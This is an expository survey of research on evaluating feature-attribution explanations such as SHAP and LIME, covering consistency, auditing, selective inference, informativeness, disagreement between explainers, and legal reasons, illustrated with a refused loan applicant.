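Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent, because under local accuracy two people with identical lists must have identical predictions. The equal split is perfectly consistent for the same reason, so this result is not evidence that SHAP credits the right features. LIME is not perfectly consistent. Dasgupta and colleagues do not assess the sufficiency of either method, because it is unclear when one person's list of numbers applies to someone else.

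Estimating the measures requires explanations that recur. For each sampled instance, the estimator finds the others that share its explanation and calculates what fraction of them have the same prediction. An explanation that appears only once counts as zero. The sample therefore has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of different explanations. When a decision tree with 2,048 leaves served as both model and explanation, the true value was 1, but the estimate took 4,300 samples to reach 0.9.

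If every explanation is unique, no sample is large enough to estimate an explainer's consistency and sufficiency. Dasgupta and colleagues prove this by constructing two explainers that give the same explanations on every finite sample, although both measures are 1 for one explainer and 0.5 for the other. In an experiment on film reviews, both estimates were zero for an explainer that highlighted every word of each review, even though the true values were 1.

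SHAP values have the same problem because they usually run to many decimal places. On US census data, SHAP's estimated consistency was 0.02. It rose to 0.11 when the values were rounded to two decimals and to 0.95 when they were rounded to one. On a chess dataset, the estimate was still zero with values rounded to one decimal, but 0.33 when only their signs were kept. Rounding makes the estimate possible but changes what it measures, because rounded values no longer have to add up to the prediction.

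The results also depend on the population. Dasgupta and colleagues split the census data into two groups with different shares of high earners. Among four explainers, SHAP was the most consistent in one group and Anchors was the most consistent in the other. Anchors explains a prediction with a rule such as "education of nine years or less and no capital gains". A bank that tests its explainer on existing customers may need to repeat the test when it enters a new market.

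### What an outside auditor can check

The bank can run these tests itself, but applicants may not trust it to report the results honestly. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg ask what an outside auditor could verify. The auditor could be a consumer group that collects applications, decisions and explanations from many people, but it cannot query the model or choose the applicants.

Each explanation consists of a region around the applicant and a simple rule, g, that should agree with the model there. The explanation's local loss is the probability that the rule and the model disagree on a random person from the region. The auditor picks a tolerable loss, γ, and tries to estimate the share of all explanations whose local loss exceeds γ.

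To check a rule, the auditor needs other people in its region. The number of cases required therefore depends on the locality, λ, which is the smallest share of the population that any region contains. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that any auditing method with fewer than roughly 1/λ cases will fail at least a third of the time for some combination of model and explainer. If some regions contain one applicant in a million, the auditor needs on the order of a million applications.

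They also describe an auditing method that succeeds, leaving aside constants and logarithms, with

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases, where ε₁ is the permitted relative error in γ and ε₂ the permitted error in the estimated share. With λ = 0.01 and the other three quantities at 0.1, this comes to about a million. That many cases are enough, but fewer may do. The method splits the cases in two and uses one half to check the explanations given to the other, which makes it a separate test in the strict sense.

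An explainer cannot always avoid small regions. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres in d dimensions, and the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the other two in another. An explainer gives a point on the outer sphere a linear rule that applies inside a ball around that point. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that either the rule disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of the cases in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of the data. With ten features, that is about one case in 20,000, and with twenty, less than one in a billion.

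They expect LIME to have similarly tiny regions on images, because a linear rule for the patches of one photograph would work on almost no other natural photograph. Tabular LIME at its default settings uses a much wider neighbourhood, which should make it easier to check but also more likely to fail. The theorems do not cover SHAP, because it specifies neither a region nor a rule for classifying other people.

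The lower bound applies to the worst case and to an auditor with very limited access. A regulator able to query the bank's model could create as many applications inside a region as needed, though some might describe people who do not exist. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need this deeper access when data have many features. They also regard a low loss as necessary but not sufficient for trust, because a rule can match the model's decisions and still be misleading in other ways.

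### Testing a region on the image that suggested it

The 2026 review *Inference conditional on selection* describes another form of circularity, double dipping, which it defines as using the same data both to choose a statistical question and to answer it. It traces warnings about the practice to the 1940s and finds it still common in neuroscience, genomics and ecology.

Suppose an image consists of 100 pixels of noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average of ten pixels chosen in advance will usually lie within about 0.3 of zero, but the ten brightest pixels will average about 1.7. An ordinary test that assumes those ten were chosen in advance will give a highly significant result, even though the image contains only noise.

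In *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023) address this problem for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. They compare the average brightness of the highlighted region in a patient's brain scan with that of the same region in a healthy person's scan. Because the region was selected using the patient's scan, the difference is biased upwards.

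Their remedy is selective inference, which compares the observed difference only with differences that could have arisen when the network highlighted the same region:

p = Pr( |T| ≥ |T observed|, given the same highlighted region )

Here T is the difference in average brightness, and the probability assumes that the two scans do not really differ in that region. To calculate this probability, Miwa and colleagues vary T while holding the rest of the image data fixed. Many networks consist of piecewise linear operations, so the program can find exactly which values of T leave the highlighted region unchanged. It then compares the observed value of T with a normal distribution restricted to those values.

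In one scan without a tumour, the ordinary p-value was 0.00, which would count as a discovery, while the selective p-value was 0.43. In a scan with a tumour, both were 0.00. On simulated images of pure noise, the ordinary test produced too many false positives, while the selective test kept the false positive rate at the intended 5%. A Bonferroni correction, which allows for every region the network might have chosen, also controlled false positives. But an image with n pixels has 2ⁿ possible regions, so it missed many real differences.

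The method assumes normally distributed noise that is independent from pixel to pixel and has a known variance. It tests a hypothesis about the two scans and uses the network only to choose the region to compare. A small p-value is therefore evidence of a real difference between the scans in that region, but not evidence that the network based its prediction on that difference.

Later work extends the approach to other ways of choosing what to test. *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (2024) applies it to attention maps, which show how a network weights parts of an image. In *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (2026), which deals with pathology images, the data determine both the item to test and the reference item, and the p-value accounts for both choices. *si4onnx* (2025) is a Python package for selective inference on deep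 learning models.

LIME double dips on a small scale when it uses the same altered copies of a text to select the K most important words and to estimate their coefficients. A word that looked strong by chance may therefore keep an exaggerated coefficient. LIME can avoid this by making new copies after it has chosen the words, which is simpler than selective inference but requires more queries.

### Models that have already seen the instance

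The instance may also have been in the model's own training data. If a network memorised a photograph, an explanation of its prediction may describe features that matter only for that photograph. This does not affect the refused applicant, because the bank trained its model on past loans, but it can affect researchers who explain cases from their training data.

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, divide a dataset into five parts and train five models, each on all but a different part. For each image, they compare the explanation of the prediction from the model that did not train on it with the explanation from each of the four models that did. They measure the distance between two explanations as 1 minus the absolute rank correlation of their pixel scores.

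Two scores, MeGe and ReCo, summarise these distances. MeGe is high when the explanations stay similar across pairs of models that both classify the image correctly. ReCo, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how well a single distance cut-off separates those pairs from pairs in which one model is wrong, since models that disagree should have different explanations.

Fel and colleagues tested seven explanation methods for images, but not LIME or SHAP. The most similar method they tested was RISE, which also hides random parts of an image and records the model's output. On a subset of the ImageNet photographs, RISE had a ReCo of 0.59, compared with 0.20 for plain gradients and 0.02 for SmoothGrad. Its MeGe was 0.66, compared with 0.40 for plain gradients and 0.36 for SmoothGrad. MeGe cannot fall below 0.5 under the published formula and distance, so the MeGe values are safer to use as a ranking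 than as measurements.

MeGe and ReCo scores both fell when Fel and colleagues damaged the models by adding noise to their weights or training them on partly wrong labels, so the two scores depend on the quality of the model as well as that of the explainer. A faithfulness score hardly changed. A faithful explanation of a bad model should still count as faithful, although Fel and colleagues present this result as a weakness of faithfulness.

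The type of network also had a large effect. Fel and colleagues trained networks whose output cannot change faster than their input, and compared them with ordinary networks of similar accuracy on small photographs. From the ordinary networks to the constrained ones, ReCo rose from 0.15 to 0.90 for SmoothGrad and from 0.52 to 0.84 for RISE, but fell from 0.49 to 0.24 for one method, Grad-CAM++.

Explanations can also get a high MeGe because they all resemble the image, as happens with some methods that multiply their scores by the pixel values. An explainer that ignored the model and traced the outlines in the image would get a perfect MeGe. A low MeGe is ambiguous too, because equally accurate models may use different features.

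## How much an attribution reveals about the model

The refused applicant cannot query the bank's model or collect other people's explanations. She has her score of 0.62 and a list of four numbers. How much she can learn about the model from the list depends on which models could have produced the same score and list, and on how differently those models score other applications.

### Two models with the same score and slope

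The simplest explanation of a smooth model is its gradient, which lists how fast the output changes as each feature changes. Suppose the bank uses one of two models. With d as her debt in thousands and her other values fixed, they return

A: 0.62 + 0.02(d − 14)

B: 0.62 + 0.02(d − 14) − 0.01(d − 14)²

| Debt | 10,000 | 12,000 | 14,000 | 16,000 | 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
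| Model B | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

At the applicant's current debt of 14,000, both models return 0.62 and have a slope of 0.02. They differ at every other debt. If she pays off 4,000, model B returns 0.38, which is below the limit of 0.40, and accepts her, while model A still refuses her. The gradient is correct for both models, so she cannot use it to work out which result to expect.

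She could learn more if the bank guaranteed that the slope never changes by more than 0.002 per thousand of debt. That would rule out model B, whose slope changes ten times as fast. Her score at 10,000 would then have to lie within 0.016 of 0.54, so she would know that paying off 4,000 is not enough.

### When an explanation is informative

Günther and his co-authors build a general definition on this idea. They start with a set, F, of all the functions the reader considers possible models, such as all decision trees of depth three. Learning the prediction narrows F to F_predict, the functions that return 0.62 for this applicant. Learning the explanation narrows F_predict to F_explain, the functions that also have the same explanation.

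An explanation is non-trivial if it removes at least one function, but that is a low bar. A decision tree's output is flat except at its splits, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A gradient of zero rules out only the trees that split exactly at one of the applicant's values, which leaves nearly every tree in place. Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation informative only if it makes the remaining set less complex:

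Rₙ(F_explain) < Rₙ(F_predict)

Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit pure noise. To compute it, one draws n random inputs, tosses a coin for each to label it +1 or −1, and picks the function in the set that best matches the labels. The score for that draw is the average of label times output, and Rₙ is the expected score over all draws:

Rₙ(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

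Here σᵢ is the coin toss for input xᵢ. A set with only one function scores 0, because a fixed function matches random labels no better than chance. The set of all functions with outputs between −1 and 1 scores 1, because for any labels, it contains a function that matches them perfectly. The set of constant functions falls in between. With two inputs, it scores 1 when the coins agree and 0 when they differ, so its average score is 0.5.

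The table gives the main results for four kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | Not informative if the reader knows only that the model is | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable, or a polynomial of any degree | The slopes are bounded and change slowly |
| Interventional SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| An Anchors rule with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
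| A counterfactual | Continuous, or a decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |

For gradients, the proof generalises the example of models A and B. Any differentiable function that fits the random labels can be bent near the applicant to give it the required slope there. If the bend is confined to a neighbourhood small enough to miss the random inputs, the function still fits their labels. The complexity is therefore 1 both before and after the reader learns the gradient. Limiting only the model's steepness does not prevent this, because the slope could still change abruptly next to the applicant. The limit must also cover how fast the slope changes, as the bank's guarantee did.

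SHAP is harder to analyse because it uses outputs far from the instance. But every altered copy it makes, apart from those that give the average prediction, keeps at least one of the applicant's values. If the features are continuous, a randomly drawn person almost never shares an exact value with her. A deep enough tree can put each of those people in a separate tiny leaf, with any output, without affecting her SHAP values. The argument does not directly apply to features such as missed payments, because many people have missed exactly three.

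SHAP can be exactly correct without being informative. For a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, interventional SHAP returns the height of each curve at the applicant's value, minus the curve's average. If the curves can be trees of any depth, they could still have any shape at other values.

### Explanations that cover a region

Günther and his co-authors also make explanations informative by adding to them instead of restricting the model. A rule that holds for everyone it covers is informative even for trees of unlimited depth, and so is a counterfactual with a guarantee that no closer application would get a different decision. Most counterfactual software searches for a nearby input with a different outcome but doesn't guarantee that it is the closest. For models with bounded slopes, a gradient becomes informative if the developer also certifies how much the gradient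 can vary within a stated distance of the instance.

Each addition turns a statement about one applicant into a statement about a region. An outside auditor could check that statement, but would need a very large sample if the region is small. Günther and colleagues consider local explanations unsuitable for auditing and regulation without such additions or an assurance that the model is simple.

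### What the definition leaves out

An explanation can be informative in this sense and still be useless to the applicant. The proof for shallow trees uses only the sum of the SHAP values. Because of local accuracy, subtracting that sum from f(x) gives the model's average prediction, and a shallow tree with a known average cannot fit every set of random labels. The equal split has the same sum, so it is informative by the same proof, even though it credits every feature equally. The bank could have given the same information by stating its average score of 0.20.

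An explanation can also be uninformative in this sense and still be useful. Suppose the bank truthfully reports that it refuses 80% of applicants with three or more missed payments. Predicting "refuse" for these applicants will be right 80% of the time. But if the model could be a tree of any depth, the report is uninformative, because for any labels on a finite sample, some tree matches them and still refuses 80% of these applicants overall. Rademacher complexity depends on the most flexible function left in the set, while a person making predictions cares about typical cases.

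The theorems also assume that the reader knows almost nothing about the model. Models trained on real data are usually much less erratic than the worst function in their class. For example, the curves that Selbæk and Hammer built from SHAP values reproduced most of the variation in real models' outputs on new data. The theorems still hold, but their negative results are a poor guide to how much SHAP reveals about an ordinary credit model.

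Günther and his co-authors assume that the explainer computes every quantity exactly, so sampling errors can only make an explanation less informative. They acknowledge that their framework detects whether an explanation carries information but does not measure how much. For example, a model whose slope can change at an enormous but finite rate still counts as simple enough, although its gradient would be useless a short distance away.

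### Guessing what a change will do

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether someone who sees only the attribution can tell how the model responds when a feature changes.

Their theorems cover attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is another name for local accuracy. When a model is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, a linear method gives each feature the attribution it would get if its curve were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The equal split is complete but not linear in this sense.

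The two properties together determine a feature's attribution in any model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The attribution is the height of the feature's curve at x minus the curve's average over the reference data. Suppose 40% of the bank's past customers owed 6,000 and 20% owed each of the other amounts in the table below. The table shows what debt adds to the score in four possible models.

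| Model | 6,000 | 12,000 | 14,000 | 16,000 | Attribution at 14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | +0.14 |
| Q | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | +0.14 |
| R | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | +0.14 |
| S | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0 |

An applicant who owes 14,000 and pays off 2,000 lowers her score under P, raises it under Q and leaves it unchanged under R. Debt has an attribution of +0.14 under all three. Under S, debt has an attribution of zero, yet small changes in debt affect her score exactly as they do under P.

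Bilodeau and his co-authors prove that such models exist for any attribution and any behaviour near the instance. Anyone who reads only the attribution must then give the same verdict for P and Q. If they say "paying off debt helps" with probability p, they are right about P with probability p and right about Q with probability 1 − p. The two always add up to 1, as they do for someone who tosses a coin. In the language of hypothesis tests,

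specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where each term is the chance of a correct verdict on the worst model of its kind.

The theorem requires the feature to vary continuously around the instance, with some of the reference data outside the neighbourhood in question. It also requires the set of possible models to include functions made of a few straight pieces, as the set of ordinary neural networks does. The theorem does not apply when the reader knows that the model is linear, because the attribution then determines the slope.

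The result covers two common uses of attributions. One is recourse, where a person wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature, and the other is checking whether a model responds at all to a feature it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. Model S shows why that inference can fail, though not that it failed in that study. The theorem does not address how to divide the gap between a prediction and the average, which is the question SHAP was designed to answer.

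A worst-case theorem may not matter in practice, so Bilodeau and his co-authors looked at easier cases. For one family of simple curves, they prove that the attribution's sign differs from the slope's at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight real datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted these changes little better than chance in almost every experiment.

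Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks but no better than chance on others. Every method was close to chance on images. The experiment's version of LIME sampled much closer to the instance than the standard package does by default, so the results are weak evidence about LIME as most people run it.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. If its output cannot change faster than a known rate, enough random queries near the instance will show whether a feature matters. In their example, ten features vary together by up to 5%, and a user needs roughly 20,000 queries for a 90% chance of detecting any 1% change in the output. By their formula, five queries would be enough for a single feature. The refused applicant needs only one, because she could ask the bank to score the application she is thinking of making.

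### Irrelevant features at the top of the list

The computer scientist Joao Marques-Silva and his co-authors dispute that an attribution is a fair guide even to which features mattered, let alone to the effect of a change. They count a feature as relevant only if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree with four features in which the only irrelevant one has the largest absolute Shapley value. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that, for a single instance, an irrelevant feature can have a nonzero score while a relevant one has a score of zero. Yes-or-no functions with this fault exist for every even number of features from four upwards.

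When outputs can take more than two values, two features are enough. Suppose a bank charges customers with a steady job an account fee of 1. Customers without one pay nothing if they have a guarantor and 4 if they don't. Half of the customers have a steady job and half have a guarantor, independently. The average fee is 1.5, and a customer with both a job and a guarantor pays 1.

If SHAP reveals her job first, the expected fee falls from 1.5 to 1, and revealing the guarantor then changes nothing. If it reveals the guarantor first, the expected fee falls from 1.5 to 0.5, and revealing the job raises it to 1. Averaging the two orders gives

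steady job: ½[−0.5 + 0.5] = 0

guarantor: ½[0 − 1] = −0.5

The customer's job alone guarantees the fee of 1, and losing her guarantor would not change it. SHAP nevertheless gives the guarantor all the credit and her job none. Because the features are independent, observational and interventional SHAP give the same attributions, and neither evaluates the model on a customer who could not exist.

The numbers are correct by SHAP's own standard, because they measure how learning each fact changes the expected fee. But a customer who reads "guarantor −0.5, steady job 0" will probably conclude that her guarantor saves her money.

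The logical definition of relevance also has weaknesses. It doesn't measure importance, so it cannot separate a decisive feature from one that barely matters. Because it requires a guarantee over every possible input, one strange output on an unusual input can make a feature relevant, and in a complicated model nearly every feature may count as relevant. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* reports a milder case, a dataset called parity5+5, in which most features were relevant and the one irrelevant feature scored below several of them.

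### Why explainers disagree

People who use several explainers soon find that the explanations contradict one another. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed had encountered this in their daily work. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe a diabetes prediction in which the patient's body mass index counts against diabetes under SHAP but in favour of it under integrated gradients.

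Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods all fit a linear function to the model near the instance, but differ in how they define "near" and how they measure the error of the fit. LIME and KernelSHAP compare outputs on altered copies of the instance, which they weight differently. SmoothGrad compares slopes close to the instance, and integrated gradients compares them along a line from the instance to a reference input.

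Even a linear model can have several correct lists of attributions. For example, let f = 3x₁ + x₂, with the instance at (1, 5) and average feature values of (1, 3).

| What the method measures | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 3 | 1 |
| Contribution compared with an input of zero | 3 | 5 |
| Contribution compared with the average | 0 | 2 |

The slopes rank x₁ first, while the other two rows rank x₂ first. In the last row x₁ contributes nothing, because its value in this instance is average. All three rows are correct, but a reader who takes each one as a ranking of importance will see a contradiction.

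Han and her co-authors prove a "no free lunch" theorem for nonlinear models. However well a simple explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the worst error of the best simple function fitted to all inputs. It therefore makes sense to look for the best explainer only after specifying the neighbourhood.

How explainers rank in a test also depends on how the test alters the features. Han and colleagues explained a network that predicts life expectancy, then altered the features each method scored as unimportant and measured how much the output changed. When they set those features to zero, the methods that also compare the instance with zero did best, including LIME and KernelSHAP. When they added a little noise instead, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best. A bank could therefore make almost any of these explainers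 look best by choosing the test that matches it.

### A simulation with known effects

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, tested whether the methods disagree when the correct answer is known. They generated outcomes by adding up 12 separate effects and some noise:

Y = β₀ + β₁g(X₁) + … + β₁₂g(X₁₂) + ε

The function g was linear in some runs and bent or broken in others. Neural networks were trained on the data, and attributions were computed for 1,000 new instances. For each feature, the attributions were correlated with the true effects βⱼg(Xⱼ) across those instances. Each setting was repeated 200 times.

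Shapley-based methods, including SHAP, tracked the true effects closely, as did integrated gradients when the reference input was the average. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad often had correlations around zero, and strongly negative ones for yes-or-no features. The linear example shows why gradients fail this test. The slope for x₂ is 1 for everybody, so it cannot reflect differences in x₂ between people.

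In another task, Koenen and Wright generated data with 20 features, only ten of which affected the outcome, and tested how well each method identified those ten for every instance. For linear effects and categorical features, plain gradients separated the relevant features from the irrelevant ones almost perfectly, even with little training data. A feature with a slope of 3 still has a gradient of 3 when its value is average, but its contribution relative to the average is then zero.

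From these results, Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines cause most of the disagreement. The correlations support this only in part, because correlation ignores shifts and changes of scale. Adding 3 to everyone's attribution for x₂ leaves the correlation unchanged but can move x₂ from the bottom of one person's list to the top. Two methods can therefore rank applicants the same way by the effect of debt and still differ on whether debt or income mattered more for one applicant, which is the only comparison she receives. The simulation also left out correlated features and interactions, which cause much of SHAP's trouble elsewhere.

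When features are correlated, their rankings can conflict even if everyone uses the same explainer. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) starts from the fact that equally accurate models can rely on different members of a correlated pair. If a bank's model relies more on debt and its retrained replacement relies more on monthly repayments, a ranking of the two features can stay the same only by being unfaithful to one of the models. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the pair unranked. A computer proof checker has verified the argument's logic, but that doesn't guarantee that any particular dataset has such rival models. Instability under retraining matters less to an applicant who wants to know about the model that refused her than to a researcher studying what causes default.

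### Choosing and combining explainers

Rawal, Fu and their co-authors propose a score, AXE, for choosing between conflicting feature lists. It measures how well a list's top features recover the model's prediction from a dataset. It does not compare lists with a supposedly correct one, or give an explainer a higher score for matching the model's behaviour on artificial inputs. They report that AXE detects a known attack in which a model's owner hides its use of a protected characteristic from LIME and SHAP.

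AXE gives an explanation a high score when its top-ranked features predict the model's output, whether or not the model uses them. In the example of two coins that agree 90% of the time, the coin the model doesn't use predicts its output 90% of the time, so an explanation that ranks that coin first would score well. Such an explanation is useful to someone who wants to anticipate the model's decisions, but not to an applicant who plans to change one feature by itself.

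Agreement between methods is another possible guide. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, argue that an explanation deserves more trust if different methods arrive at it, much as scientists trust a result that several kinds of experiment confirm. But the methods can all agree and be wrong, so Schuster and Boge first require each method to give consistent explanations when only irrelevant details change.

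Agreement between explainers is stronger evidence when their methods are more independent. If LIME and KernelSHAP replace hidden features with the same values, an error caused by those values will appear in both attributions. Agreement between KernelSHAP and a method that uses only the model's gradients would be stronger evidence, but the two measure different quantities, so they can disagree even when both are right.

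Combining the lists has the same problem. Averaging the three rows for 3x₁ + x₂ gives 2 for x₁ and about 2.7 for x₂, which are neither slopes nor contributions relative to any single baseline. Banegas-Luna, Martínez-Cortés and Pérez-Sánchez (2023), in *Fighting the disagreement in Explainable Machine Learning with consensus*, use a more elaborate formula that also includes the model's accuracy and class probabilities. They report that it gave more consistent explanations on four synthetic datasets than other ways of combining them. But explanations can easily be consistent without being accurate, as the equal split shows.

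*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) changes the model instead. Its training method rewards the network for both accuracy and agreement between explainers, and the developer decides how much weight agreement gets. If the bank did this, the applicant would get more consistent explanations, but of a different model, which might also give her a different score.

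## Whether an attribution states the model's reasons

A letter telling the refused loan applicant that missed payments added 0.25 to her score seems to give her a reason. "Reason" can mean at least three things here: a factor used in computing the score, a change that would have altered the outcome, or a justification that the bank is entitled to rely on and that she can contest, for example by showing that its record of her payments is wrong.

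Even in a simple program, the factors used to reach a decision can differ from those that would change it if altered and from those that justify it. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to anyone who has missed three payments or owes more than 10,000, and its program checks the payments first. If an applicant fails both tests, the program stops after the first, so her missed payments are the only factor it used. Clearing them would not get her the loan, because the program would then check her debt and refuse her for that. Her debt would also justify the refusal under the bank's policy, although it played no part in the computation. A program that checked debt first would make the same decision about every applicant, so LIME and SHAP could not show which factor the bank's program had used.

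### One list for two opposite rules

Let x₁ be 1 if an applicant has missed three or more payments, and x₂ be 1 if she owes more than 10,000. An output of 1 means refusal. The AND model outputs 1 only if both features are 1, and the OR model outputs 1 if either is. The instance is (1, 1), and the explainer sets absent features to their baseline value of 0.

| Features known | AND model | OR model |
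|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Missed payments only | 0 | 1 |
| Debt only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Averaging over the two orders gives the Shapley value of missed payments:

AND: φ₁ = ½[(0 − 0) + (1 − 0)] = 0.5

OR: φ₁ = ½[(1 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0.5

Debt gets the same value by symmetry, so the attributions are (0.5, 0.5) for both models. Under AND, the applicant can get the loan by fixing either problem, but under OR she has to fix both. Proving that the bank recorded the missed payments by mistake would therefore overturn the refusal only under AND. She can't tell from her attributions which model refused her.

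Other reference data would give the two models different lists but would not solve the problem. If the explainer sets each feature by an independent fair coin flip, each feature gets 0.375 under AND and 0.125 under OR. These figures differ only because the average predictions do (0.25 and 0.75), and the equal split would give the same ones.

LIME can distinguish the two models if it gives more weight to copies closer to the instance. If it halves a copy's weight for each feature set to 0 and uses no penalties, each coefficient is 0.67 under AND and 0.33 under OR. As the weights become more local, the coefficients approach 1 under AND and 0 under OR. Coefficients of 0 are accurate under OR, since changing either feature alone doesn't change the output. But someone who takes the coefficients to show which features the model used would conclude that it used neither.

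Neither list has a term for the combination of the two features. This term can be calculated from the table as the output with both features known, minus the outputs with each known alone, plus the output with neither known. It is +1 for AND, where both features are required, and −1 for OR, where either is enough. Adding such terms makes an explanation longer, though, because a model with 30 features has 435 pairs, as well as larger combinations.

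### Rudin's argument

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) builds on her reasoning. If a surrogate matched the original model on every input, nobody would need the original. An explanation that differs from the model must be wrong somewhere, and the person receiving it usually can't tell where.

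This applies most directly to a surrogate like LIME's, whose predictions can disagree with the model's. A SHAP list makes no predictions about other inputs. The values (0.5, 0.5) are correct for both the AND model and the OR model, so it is a mistake to read them as the rule the bank applied.

The philosopher Will Fleisher defends post-hoc methods against what he calls the rationalization objection. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, reconstructs it as an argument with three premises:

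1. The explaining model computes a different function from the original.
2. It is also imperfectly faithful, meaning that its outputs sometimes differ from the original's.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably gives no significant understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third because scientific models often have the same faults. The ideal gas law treats molecules as perfectly elastic spheres that take up almost no space and do not attract one another. No such molecules exist, and the law's predictions are accurate only under certain conditions. Yet a student who learns the law understands something about why a heated gas expands. Biologists have also used a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing bat population to explain why vampire bats share food.

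Fleisher says such deliberate falsehoods can help by making a model simple enough to follow, marking the factors that make no real difference, and removing some genuine influences so that a particular pattern stands out. He argues that LIME's falsehoods do the same. LIME replaces a complicated function with a short sum, greys out the unimportant parts of a picture, and ignores large changes to focus on small ones that a person might actually make.

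The comparison with physics is weaker when the user doesn't know the limits of the approximation. Physicists have measured where the gas law fails and have a more accurate equation for those conditions, but a loan applicant with a LIME chart doesn't know where the approximation fails and has no better one to use there. A coefficient near zero also doesn't always mean that a factor is unimportant. A very local LIME gives zeros to both features of the OR model, even though together they decide the outcome. Tabular LIME also does not concentrate on small changes at its default settings.

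Fleisher concedes that simplicity alone is little evidence that an explanation is a useful idealization, because it is easy to invent a simple model that is false. He wants people to judge explanations as they judge scientific models, partly by their predictive success. He also acknowledges that explainers often disagree, that attackers can fool some of them, and that successful uses may be rare at present. He concludes that post-hoc explanation is not misguided in principle. That seems right, but only tests against the model can settle whether a particular list of attributions gives understanding.

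### Faithful to what?

The gas law describes only the gas, but an explanation of a prediction could describe at least two things, the model or the part of the world the model describes. Babic and Cohen say explicitly that an explainer approximates the black-box model, not the true relationship the model was built to estimate. Much of the writing on faithfulness is less clear about this.

In a well-known medical case, a model trained on hospital records predicted a low risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. Asthma does not protect people from pneumonia, but more of these patients survived because doctors knew they were in danger and sent them quickly to intensive care. An attribution showing that asthma lowered the predicted risk would be faithful to the model but dangerously wrong about the disease. A developer needs that attribution to check the model, but a doctor deciding whom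 to send home needs to know that it does not describe asthma's effect on patients.

An explanation could also aim to match the steps of the computation, as the example of the bank's program that never reads the debt shows. Calling an explanation faithful is therefore incomplete without specifying whether it should match the outputs, the steps that produced them, or the facts behind the data.

### Reasons in law

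Babic and Cohen apply the dispute to law with the example of an imaginary law school that admits students based on their college grade average and their score on the LSAT, the admission test. A small neural network separates admission from rejection with a curved boundary. An explainer approximates the curve with a straight line, which fits well around an LSAT score of 165. At 175, the line puts the minimum grade average at about 3.0, but the network's minimum is 3.4, so a rejected applicant who used the line to plan her next year would aim too low.

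LIME would not normally give her that line, because it fits a new one for every applicant. Babic and Cohen anticipate this reply and think it makes matters worse. Two rejected applicants could compare their explanations and find that, under the rule given to one, the school should have admitted the other. They call such explanations insincere by design, though they say they don't attribute intentions to an algorithm.

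Giving applicants different lines is not in itself a contradiction, because a curve has a different slope at each point. The charge of insincerity is fair if the school presents one applicant's line as the rule it applied to everyone, but much weaker if it describes the line as an approximation for people very like her and tells her how far it holds.

Babic and Cohen compare explainers to a court clerk. A judge denies a prisoner parole, and the clerk, asked why, searches the morning's decisions for a pattern. Everyone who got parole had earned a high school equivalency diploma, so the clerk tells the prisoner that he was refused for lack of one. The clerk could just as well have noticed that everyone who got parole was wearing a blue T-shirt. Babic and Cohen argue that an algorithm cannot distinguish these two explanations.

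Explainers that work only from past decisions, such as Cohort Shapley and DFAX, can credit a feature that correlates with the model's decisions but doesn't affect them. LIME and interventional SHAP can test a feature by changing it and querying the model again. If the decision never changes, the feature doesn't matter. They can still make the same mistake when they have too few queries, or when the altered instance is so unusual that the model's output for it means little.

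Some legal scholars question whether people are owed the actual reason for a decision. Gillian Hadfield, whom Babic and Cohen discuss, argues that people need a justification. On her view, a bank may truthfully cite a low credit score or a short work history as long as these are legitimate grounds for refusal, whether or not they determined the algorithm's output. Philosophers call the ground on which a decision-maker acted a motivating reason, and a ground that would justify the decision a normative reason.

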